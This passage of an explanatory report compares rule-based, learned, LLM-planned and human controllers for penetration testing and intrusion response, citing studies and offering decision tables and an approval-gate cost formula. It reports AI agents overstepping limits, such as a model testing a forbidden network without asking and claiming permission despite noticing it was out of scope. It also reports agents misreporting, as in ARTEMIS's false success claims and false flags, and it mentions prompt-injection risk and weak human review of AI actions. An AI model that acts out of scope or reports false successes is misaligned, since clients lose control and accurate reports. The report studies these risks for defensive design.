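| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| Second professional | 8 | 8 | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
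| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. The ranking depends partly on the scoring. Another professional also made 13 valid findings but ranked lower because those findings took less skill.

ARTEMIS submitted false findings much more often than the professionals did. Across both versions, 7 of its 22 submissions were invalid, compared with 2 of their 71. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password. The server's reply looked like a success but had only redirected ARTEMIS to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have seen immediately.

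The same weakness with graphical interfaces made ARTEMIS miss a serious vulnerability that 80% of the professionals found. But working through text had an advantage. An old server had a management page that modern browsers wouldn't open, so the professionals gave up on it. ARTEMIS connected without a browser and found a vulnerability that none of the professionals found.

ARTEMIS was also better at following up several leads. It could assign another model to each lead and had up to eight working at once. One professional noticed a vulnerable server and never returned to it. However, ARTEMIS tended to submit a finding and move on, while the best professionals used a first break-in to gain further access.

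To test whether ARTEMIS had missed vulnerabilities because it lacked skill, the researchers gave the GPT-5 version hints about four of them. It found each one with at least one level of hint, so the difficulty was apparently knowing where to look.

The mixed version, which came second, cost about $59 an hour, almost the same as a professional at about $60. The GPT-5 version cost about $18 an hour and came seventh.

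A rough cost per valid finding uses ten hours at each rate:

- GPT-5 version: $182 / 6 ≈ $30
- Mixed version: $590 / 9 ≈ $66
- Professionals: $6,000 / 69 ≈ $87

These figures exclude the cost of supervising the agents. A researcher watched each session and could stop it, while an IT employee monitored the network. Adding one supervisor at $60 an hour would raise the GPT-5 version's cost to about $130 per finding. None of the agents or professionals went out of scope, but the results may differ for an agent running unattended overnight, because nobody could stop it before a mistake spreads.

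Ten hours is also short for a penetration test, which usually takes one or two weeks. The university's IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked. Each agent ran only once, so luck may have affected the ranking.

### Human testers with and without a language model

Most organisations can have a tester use a model instead of choosing between the two. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched 40 testers in 20 pairs, mainly by experience, and randomly gave one tester in each pair access to Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each tester had eight hours on an identical copy of a network with one outer zone and three internal ones.

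| Result | With the model | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 |
| Mean number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Testers with findings on internal machines | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Testers who went out of scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Out-of-scope actions, all testers | 505 | 8 |

The tester with the model scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. On average, testers with the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those without it. But the highest score, 158, went to a tester without the model, while the best tester with it scored 135.

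The model mainly helped people get into the internal network. Once inside, testers with and without it had findings on a similar number of machines, averaging 7.8 and 8.0 respectively. Twelve of the 13 assisted testers entered through the same application. As a group, the unassisted testers made 16 findings that no assisted tester made, 11 of them serious. An organisation that uses the same model for every test might therefore keep missing the same weaknesses.

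The researchers also ran the model once without a tester. It made 22 valid findings and scored 76, more than the average assisted tester, but never reached an internal machine. It kept finding more flaws in one application in the outer zone. Counting findings can therefore overstate how thorough a test was. One assisted tester saw the model getting stuck on the same application, told it to try another, and got into the internal network.

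The main drawback of assistance was that more testers went out of scope. The p-value from the researchers' test (0.00098) is consistent with 14 pairs in which only the assisted tester did so and one in which only the unassisted tester did. Four people took 87% of the out-of-scope actions, but even without their pairs, 11 of 16 assisted testers went out of scope, compared with 2 of 16 unassisted testers. The model took 73 out-of-scope actions when running alone.

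All the assisted testers had told the model what was in scope. In one session, the model found a forbidden part of the network and tested it without asking. In another, it offered a forbidden network as one of several options. The tester picked it, and the model treated that as permission, even after noticing that the network wasn't on the original scope list.

The testers gave the model a median of 44 instructions in eight hours, about one every 11 minutes. The model could take many actions between instructions, so people could steer the test without seeing each target. A firewall or filter that enforces the scope works whether or not they are watching.

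The model also gave experts more to check. They examined 411 possible findings from the assisted group, almost three times the 139 from the other group, and the evidence was often spread over several files. They rejected 105 of the assisted group's findings (about 26%) and about 27 of the other group's (19%). These rates are fairly close, and some rejected findings were repeats of others rather than errors.

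The study is the best evidence on what a language model adds to a human tester because it used random assignment. The extra findings and the extra straying came from the same sessions. The study used only one network and one model, so both effects might be larger or smaller with a different combination.

### How much depends on the design and how much on the model?

Lin and colleagues' results suggest that an LLM-planned tester's performance depends on both the model and the software around it. GPT-5 scored 53.2 inside ARTEMIS, 38.6 inside Codex and 19.4 inside a simpler agent called CyAgent. Changing ARTEMIS's models raised its score from 53.2 to 95.2. Incalmo stalled early because of its rigid task structure and found nothing.

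Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, compared designs more systematically. They ran five existing systems with several models, then built their own system, PentestGPT v2. One benchmark had 104 short website break-ins. The table gives the percentage each system solved in the best of three trials:

| System | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning |
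|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | 27 | 42 | 53 |
| AutoPT | 28 | 40 | 50 |
| PentestAgent | 34 | 49 | 61 |
| VulnBot | 39 | 45 | 56 |
| Cochise | 34 | 43 | Not tested |
| PentestGPT v2 | Not tested | Not tested | 85 |

Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 improved every system by 6 to 15 percentage points and reduced the gap between the best and worst from 12 points to 9. Deng and colleagues argue that many older designs made up for weaknesses that newer models no longer have. For example, a component that summarises earlier results is less useful when the model can read much more text at once.

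A further test supports this argument. GPT-5.2 solved 54% of the tasks with only a basic command line, about as many as it solved inside the four older systems, so most of what those systems added no longer helped.

PentestGPT v2 still added 31 points to that result. Of those, better tools added 14, a planner that estimates how hard each line of attack is added 9, and a memory outside the conversation added 8. On a practice network of five Windows machines, the better tools made no difference, while the planner and the memory each added one machine, raising the number compromised from two to four. Long attacks seem to depend more on choosing which line of attack to pursue and remembering earlier findings than on better tools.

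The planner calculates a difficulty score for each line of attack:

D = 0.3H + 0.3(1 − E) + 0.2C + 0.2(1 − S)

H is the estimated number of steps left, scaled from 0 to 1. E is the strength of the evidence, C is the share of the model's context window already in use, and S is the success rate so far. The agent gathers more information if the score is above 0.6 and attacks if it is below 0.3. The language model decides what to do for scores in between.

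An agent that has repeatedly failed to guess a password might have H = 0.9, E = 0.3, C = 0.5 and S = 0.2. The difficulty is then 0.27 + 0.21 + 0.10 + 0.16 = 0.74, so the agent should stop guessing and gather more information. For a confirmed weakness with H = 0.2, E = 0.8, C = 0.3 and S = 0.7, the difficulty is 0.24, so it should attack. If a line of attack stays above 0.8 after three attempts, the planner drops it. On average, PentestGPT v2 changed direction after about 5 steps, while the original PentestGPT took 12.

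This method can't distinguish a hopeless attack from one that needs a new idea. On one practice machine, the way in was through a game with an undocumented communication format. PentestGPT v2 found the game but stopped after three failed attempts. In a live competition in 2025, it broke into 10 of 13 newly released machines, including all eight rated easy or medium, but neither of the two in the hardest category.

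The researchers designed the winning system and ran the older ones with their original tools and default settings, so better tuning may explain some of its lead. The five-machine network is also too small to measure the improvement precisely.

None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. The most recent, by Yu and colleagues, used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash partly because it seldom refused authorised testing work. Current models can probably find more than these results suggest, but they may not stay in scope more reliably.

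### The four measures

The table gives the most direct evidence for each controller. An assisted tester appears under LLM-planned control because the model chose most of the individual actions. The auditability column shows repeatability for rule-based tools and the share of invalid findings for the others, which measure auditability only partially. The last column covers only staying in scope, because none of the studies measured how quickly someone could stop an attack or how much of it they could undo.

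| Controller | Speed | Auditability | Adaptability | Safety control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Bounty Hunter took over a three-machine domain in 12.5 minutes | Bounty Hunter can replay a random run from a saved seed | Caldera compromised 7% of an unfamiliar network | No direct evidence |
| Learned | No direct evidence | No direct evidence | No direct evidence for a fully learned tester; Lore, which is partly learned, compromised 97% of the network Caldera faced | No direct evidence |
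| LLM-planned | Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished nine tasks in 17 minutes with an expert's plan, but missed its goal after 199 minutes without one | 7 of ARTEMIS's 22 findings were invalid | PentestGPT v2 compromised 4 of 5 practice machines; DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash alone never reached an internal machine | ARTEMIS stayed in scope under constant watch; 15 of 20 assisted testers did not |
| Human | Professionals made 3 to 13 valid findings each in up to ten hours | 2 of 71 findings were invalid | 3 of 20 unassisted testers reached internal machines | 18 of 20 unassisted testers stayed in scope |

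## Does combining controllers remove the trade-offs?

A fast controller and a slow one can work on the same job if they handle different decisions. In the office, a rule could isolate PC-7 within seconds, and a language model could then spend several minutes investigating NightSave before deciding whether to reconnect the computer.

Robot designers adopted a similar arrangement around 1990, for reasons Gat (1998) explains in *On Three-Layer Architectures*. Earlier robots modelled their surroundings, made a plan and then followed it, but the surroundings could change during planning. Purely reactive robots, which responded directly to their sensors, were much faster, but they could drive into a wall if its echo briefly disappeared, because they didn't remember that the wall was there.

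At least three groups arrived more or less independently at a design with three layers that run at the same time. The bottom layer reacts to sensor readings and stores almost nothing. The middle layer records what has happened and chooses which reaction to use, such as following a wall or passing through a doorway. The top layer makes plans, slowly enough that the robot may switch between several reactions before a plan is ready. Gat adds that the bottom layer must detect its own failures, since the other layers can't correct a failure that goes undetected.

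Security researchers have also combined controllers in other ways, sometimes only during training. Each of the four combinations below improved on an existing controller but still has a serious weakness.

### A language model above expert-written rules

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes a penetration-testing system in which a language model plans the attack and expert-written software carries it out. The model chooses among five kinds of task: scanning a network, searching a machine for information, moving to another machine, gaining higher privileges, and copying data out. If the model chooses to move to a particular server, the software looks up the server's known weaknesses, picks a matching attack and runs it. Other components store what the attack has found and work out possible routes, which the model can look up.

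The researchers built 40 test networks of 22 to 50 machines. Each system had five attempts at a network, and succeeded if at least one attempt reached an important file or machine. They also tested altered versions of Incalmo on fewer networks:

| System | Planning model | Networks where it succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with a command line | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 of 40 |
| Incalmo | Claude Sonnet 4 | 37 of 40 |
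| Incalmo without the five tasks | Ten models, tested separately | 0 of 10 |
| Incalmo with a language model carrying out every task | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 of 3 |

In the version without the five tasks, the models could still use 19 smaller actions, such as reading a file or running one particular exploit. These matched the actions in Incalmo's own library, but the models never combined them into a successful attack. Much of Incalmo's advantage therefore seems to come from procedures that experts had already assembled. Sonnet 3.5 could do some of this work, though, since Incalmo succeeded on all three networks when the model replaced only the software for moving between machines.

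The execution layer can't make up for poor planning. The model sometimes stopped after taking one important file, although it could have looked up routes to others. Incalmo took everything important on only 9 of the 40 networks. On the three networks where Incalmo failed, the model needed to scan from inside the network as well as from outside. In another run, Claude Haiku 3.5 had the software break into the same 15 web servers twice, which wasted 35 minutes.

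Incalmo also needs the right procedures for each network. Anthropic, which employs one of the researchers, warns that the team built some of the tools for these test scenarios and that real networks would require new ones. That fits Incalmo's poor result on the university's live network. The 40 test networks also had no defenders.

### Classical planning above a language model

*Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes CheckMate, a system in which a rule-based planner directs an LLM agent. The planner keeps a list of known facts and works out which actions are possible. If it finds a sequence of actions that leads to the goal, CheckMate follows it. Otherwise, a language model picks one of the possible actions, and an LLM agent carries it out. A parser or a language model then turns the output into new facts, and the planner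 runs again.

People still have to write the actions and their preconditions. If nobody can predict an effect, such as the result of a scan, they can leave it open, and the language model fills it in afterwards.

On a benchmark of 120 practice targets with known weaknesses, CheckMate's success rate was more than 20% higher than that of Claude Code running Sonnet 4.5, which had beaten every earlier system in the researchers' tests. CheckMate gained a working command line on the target in 88% of its attempts. On 20 tasks that both systems could complete, it averaged 7.75 minutes and $0.68 per task, 54% less time and 53% less money than Claude Code.

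CheckMate was also more consistent than Claude Code. It succeeded in all three runs of every task, while Claude Code did so on about 75% of tasks.

One target ran an old version of ActiveMQ, a program that passes messages between applications. CheckMate needed three steps: it scanned every port (a numbered connection point), read the exact version from the program's web page, and ran an attack for that version. Claude Code needed 26 steps. When its first scan failed for lack of permission, it wrote its own scanning scripts instead of rerunning the command with administrator rights. It then scanned the ports in small batches, so it found ActiveMQ late, and it kept switching between attacks before finishing them.

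CheckMate's ready-made commands may explain part of its lead. The researchers gave one version of Claude Code a searchable database of specialised tools, with more than 14,000 entries, and had another version keep a structured plan in a file. CheckMate was still faster and cheaper than either, but nobody tested a version with both.

The planner can use only the actions that people have written. When those run out, CheckMate reports that the target is unsolvable, although a person might think of another attack. The planner also depends on the language model to report results correctly. If the model mistakes a failed login for a successful one, as ARTEMIS did on the university network, the planner will record the access as fact and plan its next steps from it. The experiment provides little evidence about long attacks across several machines, where planning should help most, because each target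 simulated a weakness in a single application.

### A language model as teacher

A language model can also help train a controller without choosing any actions itself. In Ask the Expert, a method from Martinez and colleagues, a learned defender chooses every action, both in training and in use. The language model only influences the scores those actions receive during training.

At intervals during training, the program sends the model up to 20 recent moments when an intruder had just reached a new machine. The model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, recommends an action for the affected machines, such as restoring them. If the defender's own choice in such a moment matches the advice, its reward becomes

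r′ = r + βw

where r is the simulator's reward, β is 0.01, and w is 1 for the recommended action and between 0.15 and 0.5 for related ones. If restoring a machine loses 1 point and the model had recommended it, the defender loses 0.99 instead. Bad advice can therefore change any single reward by at most 0.01.

The researchers compared this with ordinary training in the first two CAGE contests. These are the average scores, where zero is perfect:

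| Contest and attacker | Early, ordinary training | Early, with advice | Final, ordinary training | Final, with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 1, B-Line | −80.5 | −59.6 | −25.9 | −22.3 |
| CAGE 1, Meander | −36.8 | −27.9 | −27.7 | −9.7 |
| CAGE 2, B-Line | −89.7 | −61.3 | −21.5 | −17.9 |
| CAGE 2, Meander | −139.9 | −98.8 | −30.4 | −28.6 |

The early scores were measured at 100,000 steps (75,000 in the first row) and the final ones at 300,000. The advice reduced early losses by about a quarter to a third. The final reduction was 65% against Meander in CAGE 1 but only 6% to 17% in the other cases.

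The finished defender never calls a language model, so it decides as quickly as any other policy of its size, but it has the usual limits of a learned policy.

It's unclear how much of the improvement came from the language model. A fixed rule assigned the full bonus to restoring a machine that an intruder had just reached if the model's latest advice didn't mention that machine, and the researchers didn't test the rule alone. They also adapted the prompts to each attacker, which would be harder to do for an unknown intruder.

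Guidance from a language model can speed up a learned controller's training, but stronger guidance can also do more damage. In *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making*, Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025) steered a defender towards a language model's recommendations early in training, both when it chose actions and when it updated its policy. Compared with ordinary training, the best version earned more than twice the reward at first and reached a good policy about 4,500 episodes sooner, but its final performance was about the same.

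In another version, the language model recommended a single action at each step, and the defender became overconfident. After 80 episodes of guidance, it gave one action a probability of 99.96%, compared with about 55% for the most likely action of a defender that had trained alone for 10,000 episodes. The guided defender's scores also varied more between training runs. The best version spread the advice over several actions, which made the change to independent learning smoother.

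Tholl and colleagues noticed that their language model had biases a defender could have learned. It often put machines with "enterprise" in their names ahead of the more important operational server, despite instructions to the contrary, and it favoured machines that came early in the prompt. They replaced the names and listed the machines in order of importance, but they could do this only because they had noticed the biases.

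### Behaviour trees that train a better attacker

A behaviour tree is a set of written rules that splits a task into parts and tracks whether each part is running, has succeeded or has failed. In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, a behaviour tree helps a simulated attacker learn, and a defender then trains against that attacker.

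The researchers gave the attacker in CAGE 2 two new actions. One floods a machine with traffic, and the other breaks in with a 10% chance of detection instead of 95%. Nobody knew the best way to use them, and the contest's reward gave the attacker little guidance on the many steps needed to disrupt the main server. The tree adds rewards along the way. When both actions are available, it rewards the attacker for flooding three machines to distract the defender, then for moving through each part of the network, and finally for disrupting the server. The learned attacker also receives its current stage as an input.

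The defender was a version of KEEP trained for CAGE 2. An attacker trained with the contest's reward disrupted the main server on 15% of steps, while one trained with the tree did so on 63%. The researchers then retrained KEEP against the stronger attacker and the contest's two original attackers, B-Line and Meander. Its average score against the stronger attacker improved from −894.1 to −39.7, and that attacker no longer disrupted the server. KEEP did slightly worse against the original two, falling from −14.9 to −21.2 against B-Line and from −16.8 to −18.8 against Meander.

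Once deployed, the learned defender makes every decision, and the tree affects it only through the attacker it trained against. Experts design the tree by hand, so they must guess what kind of strategy the new actions allow. The retrained defender also faced the same attacker in testing as in training, so an attacker that learned again, or used the new actions in an unexpected order, might still succeed.

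### What can go wrong between controllers

Dividing the work lets designers use each controller for what it does well, but the controllers then have to exchange information. That exchange can fail even when each controller works as intended. In CAGE 4, for example, the scripted supervisor sent orders to defenders that were still busy. The CAGE 2 winner's method for choosing between its two policies was a similar weak point. Because of that method, retraining the winner in the behaviour-tree experiment would have required major changes, so the researchers did not retrain it.

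Controllers may also represent the same situation in different forms. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026) proposes giving LLM agents a map of possible attacks computed by a logic program, so that people can check the reasoning. Established programs of this kind need a precise list of facts about the target and rules for how one condition makes the next attack possible, but an LLM agent mostly has text. Somebody has to build a translation between the two, and if it gets a fact wrong, valid logic can still lead to a wrong plan.

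A combined system can also make it harder to tell which part made a decision. One of Incalmo's test networks is modeled on the 2017 break-in at Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. In that test, Incalmo copied private data to a web server and downloaded it from there. The language model had requested only the data, and the expert-written software had chosen the route. Explaining to a client why private records were on a public web server would require a log of the decisions in each layer, because the model's requests don't show the route.

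With that kind of log, a combination can be easier to audit than a language model alone. CheckMate's planner lists the possible actions before the model picks one, so an auditor can see the alternatives. For Ask the Expert, the auditor would also need saved copies of the language model's advice, because the model is no longer part of the system.

### Do stronger models still need the structure?

Some of this structure compensates for earlier language models' weaknesses, so it may become unnecessary as models improve. Anthropic tested this on the Equifax network by giving its models an ordinary command line and standard security tools. Claude Sonnet 3.5 never found the machines it was supposed to attack. Sonnet 4.5 recognised the vulnerable software, wrote a working attack without looking it up, and completed the task in two of five attempts.

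Without Incalmo's tools, Sonnet 4.5 made no meaningful progress on five of nine networks. In the successful run that Anthropic describes in detail, it stole at least two database files, whereas the older Sonnet 3.5 stole all 48 with Incalmo's help.

*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) also provides evidence against added structure. It compared 13 specialised penetration-testing systems with two general coding agents. Given only short prompts, the coding agents scored 72 and 69, higher than most of the specialised systems. Dividing the work among several agents brought no consistent benefit. Removing a built-in knowledge base clearly improved three of the six systems that had one, mainly because the knowledge base had suggested attacks that didn't fit the target.

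Good specialised designs could still do better. One system, LuaN1aoAgent, scored 83 with its knowledge base and 90 without it. The coding agents also have structure, since their developers built in tools and ways to manage long tasks. The comparison therefore shows that a good general design can beat a poor specialised one, but not that a model needs no design at all.

CheckMate is stronger evidence for added structure because it improved on Claude Code, which was already the best system in that comparison. PentestGPT v2 is also evidence for added structure, since it outperformed the same model with only a basic command line.

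In programming, a very simple design already does well. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents, cites a minimal agent that solves about 74% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults. The study suggests that further structure mostly improves safety and ease of use, but doesn't measure this. The benefit of added structure might shrink as models improve. Across 72 runs in *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), it helped most when a model made errors that the structure could correct. Stronger models make fewer of these errors, and unnecessary corrections can spoil answers that were already right.

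*DCAS* (2026) reports that a separate planning step improved the scores of two models in two coding agents, and proposes training models to do this planning themselves. That could make a separate planning layer unnecessary, but auditors would lose a record they could inspect.

Better models don't seem to remove the need for an independent check of the result. In *From Assistant to Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 360 runs by three LLM penetration-testing systems on known vulnerabilities. The systems reported 132 successes, but only 69 were valid. Some of the invalid ones rested on guesses or on evidence that didn't show a break-in. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.1 helped some systems more than others.

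Peng and colleagues found a similar problem. Eight of their 13 specialised systems reported a false flag at least once, for instance by mistaking encoded text for the real flag. Switching to Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 didn't stop this. A false flag can end a test early, so a better planner would still benefit from a separate program that checks whether the attack worked.

Whether a better model makes a component unnecessary probably depends on the component's purpose. A library of attacks supplies skill that a stronger model may already have. An action filter or approval gate limits what the model can do, and a more skilled model can still choose a forbidden target. Researchers could find out which other components remain useful by removing them one at a time from a system running the strongest current model and testing it on unfamiliar networks. None of these experiments did this with the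 best models of late 2026.

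## Which controller suits which task?

Because one agent can combine several controllers, its designers should choose a controller for each decision rather than one for the whole agent. In the office, how to investigate PC-7 is one decision and whether to disconnect it is another. Some decisions may not need an agent at all. DIGIT reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends first working out how much autonomy an agent needs, because the possible damage grows with its autonomy.

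Six questions then narrow the choice for each decision:

| Question | Answer | Effect on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| How soon must the controller decide? | Within milliseconds | Excludes language models and people |
| | Within a minute | Excludes people, unless one is already watching |
| | Within hours | Excludes nothing |
| Can people list the situations in advance? | Yes | Favours rules |
| | No, but they vary in familiar ways | Favours a learned controller |
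| | No | Favours a language model or a person |
| Does a faithful simulator exist? | Yes | Allows a learned controller |
| | No | Excludes a learned controller, unless it can train on a copy of the real system |
| Can somebody undo an error? | Yes, quickly | Allows action without approval |
| | No | Favours a person, an approval gate, or removing the action |
| How can anyone check success? | A program can measure it | Favours a learned or LLM-planned controller |
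| | Only by judgment | Favours a person |
| What must the record show? | What the agent did | Allows any controller with an independent log |
| | The exact cause of each action | Favours rules and excludes most other controllers |

The deadline applies to the whole response. If an intruder is likely to reach another machine within a minute, and detecting the intruder and isolating PC-7 take 7.5 seconds, the controller has about 52 seconds to decide. At the speeds measured earlier, that is enough time for a language model but not for an administrator who is asleep. A quick, reversible action, such as isolating PC-7, can also give a slower controller more time to decide.

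The office could test whether people can list the situations by writing rules based on half of its past alerts and applying them to the other half. If the rules respond sensibly to 45 of 50 alerts, they can handle those kinds of alert. The office still needs a way to recognise the other five and send them to a language model or a person, because a rule can apply to a situation that nobody considered when writing it.

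The NCSC advises putting reversibility ahead of efficiency until standards and security tools improve, according to Information Security Buzz. For PC-7, that means preferring isolation to erasing the disk, even if erasing it would be faster.

If several controllers remain, the rule-based one is usually the best choice because outsiders can check it most easily. The National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, says AI agents are particularly likely to help with repetitive, well-understood, low-risk tasks. Written rules can often do those tasks too, so an organisation should check whether it needs a language model. If no controller remains, the designers can split the decision between two controllers, or remove the dangerous actions and ask the questions again.

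### Why defenders have less freedom than attackers

In September 2026, the NCSC blog post *One does not simply defend agentically* argued that defenders can't use AI agents in the way attackers can. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, begins the post with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers face only technical problems and defenders only political ones.

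Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, summarises the argument. Attackers get a clear sign of success, such as malware contacting its owner, and an automated system can keep trying until it gets one. Defenders often have no such sign, because a quiet network could mean either that the defence worked or that the intruder is waiting. Defenders also act on the live systems they are trying to protect, so a faulty patch can cut off remote access and a bad firewall rule can stop part of the business. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and be accountable for it.

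Learned defenders have done better in simulators than in practice, partly because the CAGE simulators give the defender a score at every step and a live network doesn't.

The argument is less convincing as a reason for a person to weigh every action. In Chismon's own framework, the risk of automating an action depends on its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Isolating one laptop is low-risk by most of these criteria, since it affects one machine predictably and somebody can reverse it in seconds.

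Gibson (2026), in *Security teams can give AI more room to act*, reports a similar approach from Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at the technology company Dariel. Slankamenac would "automate according to consequence", and points out that firewalls have blocked traffic automatically for years. Actions that are limited and easy to undo need little or no approval. Actions that are harder to reverse, affect more systems or change people's access need more control, and some should be off-limits to the agent. Management would have to accept that perhaps 1 or 2% of the automatic actions will be mistakes. At that rate, a company that automatically isolates 1,000 laptops a year would have to reconnect 10 to 20 of them by hand.

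Chismon recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat reports for human analysts. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, an earlier article from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), was more hopeful, and its examples included strengthening systems and improving threat detection. The two positions are compatible because people can usually check such work before it changes a live system. The NCSC is also building Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. But Chismon says making autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy is still an unsolved problem.

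### When is an approval gate worth the wait?

An approval gate reduces errors but delays the action. Let p₀ be the probability of an error without the gate and p₁ the probability with it. L is the loss from an error, h is the harm from each minute of waiting, and t is the number of extra minutes. The expected loss is p₀L without the gate and p₁L + ht with it, so the gate pays when

(p₀ − p₁) × L > h × t

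Here is an example with invented figures. Approval cuts errors from 5% to 1%, and takes 15 minutes at a cost of $200 a minute. The gate then pays only if

L > (200 × 15) / (0.05 − 0.01) = 3,000 / 0.04 = $75,000

If wrongly isolating a laptop costs $500 in lost work, the gate prevents an average loss of $20 but costs $3,000 in waiting, so the controller should isolate the laptop without asking. Wrongly isolating a production database that takes customers' orders might cost $400,000. The gate would prevent an average loss of $16,000 for the same $3,000, so the controller should ask first.

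The answer for the database changes if an intruder may already be copying customers' records. If waiting costs $2,000 a minute, the gate saves money only if an error would cost more than $750,000, and the controller should act immediately. The cost of waiting should be an average over all the actions the controller proposes, including mistaken ones, where delay does no harm.

The result also depends heavily on how well people review requests. To cut errors from 5% to 1%, reviewers must catch four in five. The testers in Anthropic's experiment on approval fatigue caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, errors would fall only to 4.32%, and the gate would save money only if an error cost more than about $441,000. An organisation can measure its own reviewers' catch rate by occasionally adding a harmless test request that a careful reviewer should reject.

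The formula omits the cost of wrongly rejecting correct proposals. Suppose the reviewer rejects 2% of correct proposals, and each wrong rejection lets an intruder do $100,000 of damage. This adds 0.95 × 0.02 × $100,000 = $1,900 to the average cost of the gate and raises the break-even loss from $75,000 to $122,500.

The formula also treats every minute of waiting as equally harmful, but an intruder might do nothing for 14 minutes and encrypt every file in the fifteenth. It leaves out the reviewer's pay and the fact that each request can make the next review less careful. An average is also a poor guide when one error could bankrupt the company or injure somebody. The formula compares a gate only with no gate, but a filter that blocks the worst actions, or a delay that gives somebody time to cancel them, may reduce the loss more cheaply.

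### Repeating a known attack after every software change

A rule-based controller is best for replaying a known attack. For example, a company that has fixed a flaw in its login system may want to repeat the attack after each software change to check that the flaw hasn't returned. The steps are all known in advance, there is little time pressure, and the company can attack a test copy and reset it afterwards. A program can check whether the attack worked by checking whether it stole a file planted for the test.

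The attack should be the same each time so that the record shows whether the software change affected the outcome. An LLM-planned controller makes this harder. If it completes a working attack in 90% of runs, it will miss a reopened flaw in the other 10%. Running it twice would reduce the miss rate to 1% if the runs are independent, but a script avoids the problem by repeating the same attack.

The script may still break when developers redesign the login page, so it should report "could not run" separately from "blocked". Otherwise, the company may mistake a broken test for a secure system. A language model could draft the repair, and a person could review it before the next test.

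### Containing an intrusion within seconds

Only someone who is already watching can act before the deadline. Rules are the best choice for narrow actions based on clear evidence. Gibson's examples are isolating a single laptop and blocking a domain known to be malicious. Isolating a server needs a separate decision, because a mistake there could do far more damage.

A language model may be quick enough, but Slankamenac warns of prompt injection through the emails, logs and support tickets it reads. It is safer to let the model investigate after the rule has isolated the laptop, and not to let it reconnect the laptop by itself.

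A learned controller is also fast enough, but it needs a realistic environment to train in and a score that reflects what the organisation cares about. A large organisation that already maintains a working copy of its network could try one. The learned controller should start with the same few reversible actions as the rule-based controller, so that the organisation can compare their mistakes.

### Exploring an unfamiliar network

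Rules alone are inadequate for testing an unfamiliar network because nobody can list the situations that will arise in it. A learned controller is unsuitable because nobody can build a faithful simulator of the network. The best choice is a human tester working with a language model, since such testers found more than unassisted ones in the randomised trial described earlier. A separate program should try to reproduce each finding, and the log should include every command and its output.

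A firewall has to enforce the scope of a security test. Martin reports that in the summer of 2026, AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems while undergoing security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details.

Approval gates are relatively cheap here because a delay mainly wastes the tester's time. At $60 an hour, a 15-minute wait costs $15. With the same fall in errors from 5% to 1%, the gate pays for itself if an error would cost more than $375, as one that crashed a server probably would. Requiring approval for every command would still tire the reviewer, so the agent should be free to run harmless scans within the scope.

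### Testing a hospital or industrial plant in use

An error in a test on live equipment could injure someone, which can't be undone. A person should therefore choose every action that sends traffic to the equipment, with advice from an operator, who should also be able to stop the test immediately. The approval-gate formula isn't much help here, because the average loss could be small even if the test has a small chance of killing someone.

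Automation can still do much of the preparation, using the safer methods that Duggan recommends. Rule-based software can passively monitor network traffic, and a language model can read configuration files and suggest possible weaknesses. If the hospital has a spare infusion pump of the same model and software version, an agent can attack it freely. The tester can then decide whether there is any reason to repeat a successful step on equipment in use.

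There is often no need to attack a pump that a patient depends on. If a spare pump crashes when it receives a certain message, the hospital has enough evidence to block that message or ask the manufacturer for a fix. If there is no spare, it may be better to report a likely weakness than to prove it on the pump in use.

### Adjusting traffic lights

A learned controller suits traffic lights. At a busy junction, the controller decides every few seconds whether to extend a green light. Engineers can list the possible signals but not every pattern of traffic, and they have detailed traffic simulators for training the controller. A program can measure success by how long vehicles and pedestrians wait. If the controller gives one road too much time, it can correct this in the next cycle.

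Showing green to two crossing streams of traffic could cause a fatal crash, so the learned controller should set only the timing, while a separate fixed mechanism prevents conflicting green lights regardless of the controller's output. If the sensors fail, the junction can return to a fixed timetable.

A language model adds little to these routine decisions. It might help an engineer draft a plan for an unusual event, such as a marathon, and the engineer could test that plan in the simulator first. Traffic staff should supervise the junctions and be able to override the timing, for example to let an ambulance through.

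### Legal duties on oversight and logging

The European Union's AI Act contains detailed duties on human oversight and logging for "high-risk" systems, but as of December 2026 these duties don't apply yet. They will cover the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as some safety systems in critical infrastructure, and certain products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets these dates:

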